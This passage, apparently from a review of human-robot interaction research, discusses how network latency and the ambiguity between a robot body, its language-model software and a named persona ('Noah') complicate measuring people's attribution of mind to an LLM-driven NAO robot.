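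Timing is a likely weak point. Lockwood and colleagues' NAO had to photograph the speaker, turn the speech into text, send both to the model and wait for a reply. The conversations had four to eight turns in about eight minutes, although participants were also filling in ratings during that time. People read a pause in conversation as hesitation or reluctance, so a network delay could make a robot seem thoughtful or slow-witted, whereas people typing to a chatbot are used to waiting.

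One of the four participants asked the NAO whether it considered itself a robot or "simply the computer inside the robot". The conversation moved on to whether software is like a soul that could exist without its body, and whether the robot's memories lasted from one session to the next. The participant's question has practical consequences for measuring mind attribution. With Pearl or iCub, "does it have a mind?" could refer only to the robot or to a person behind it. When a language model speaks through a robot, a participant may be thinking of the robot's body, the program running in a data center, or a character called Noah, the name the researchers gave their NAO. Participants might give the robot, the voice and the chat window the same rating if they attribute a mind to the program, but different ratings if they attribute it to the robot.
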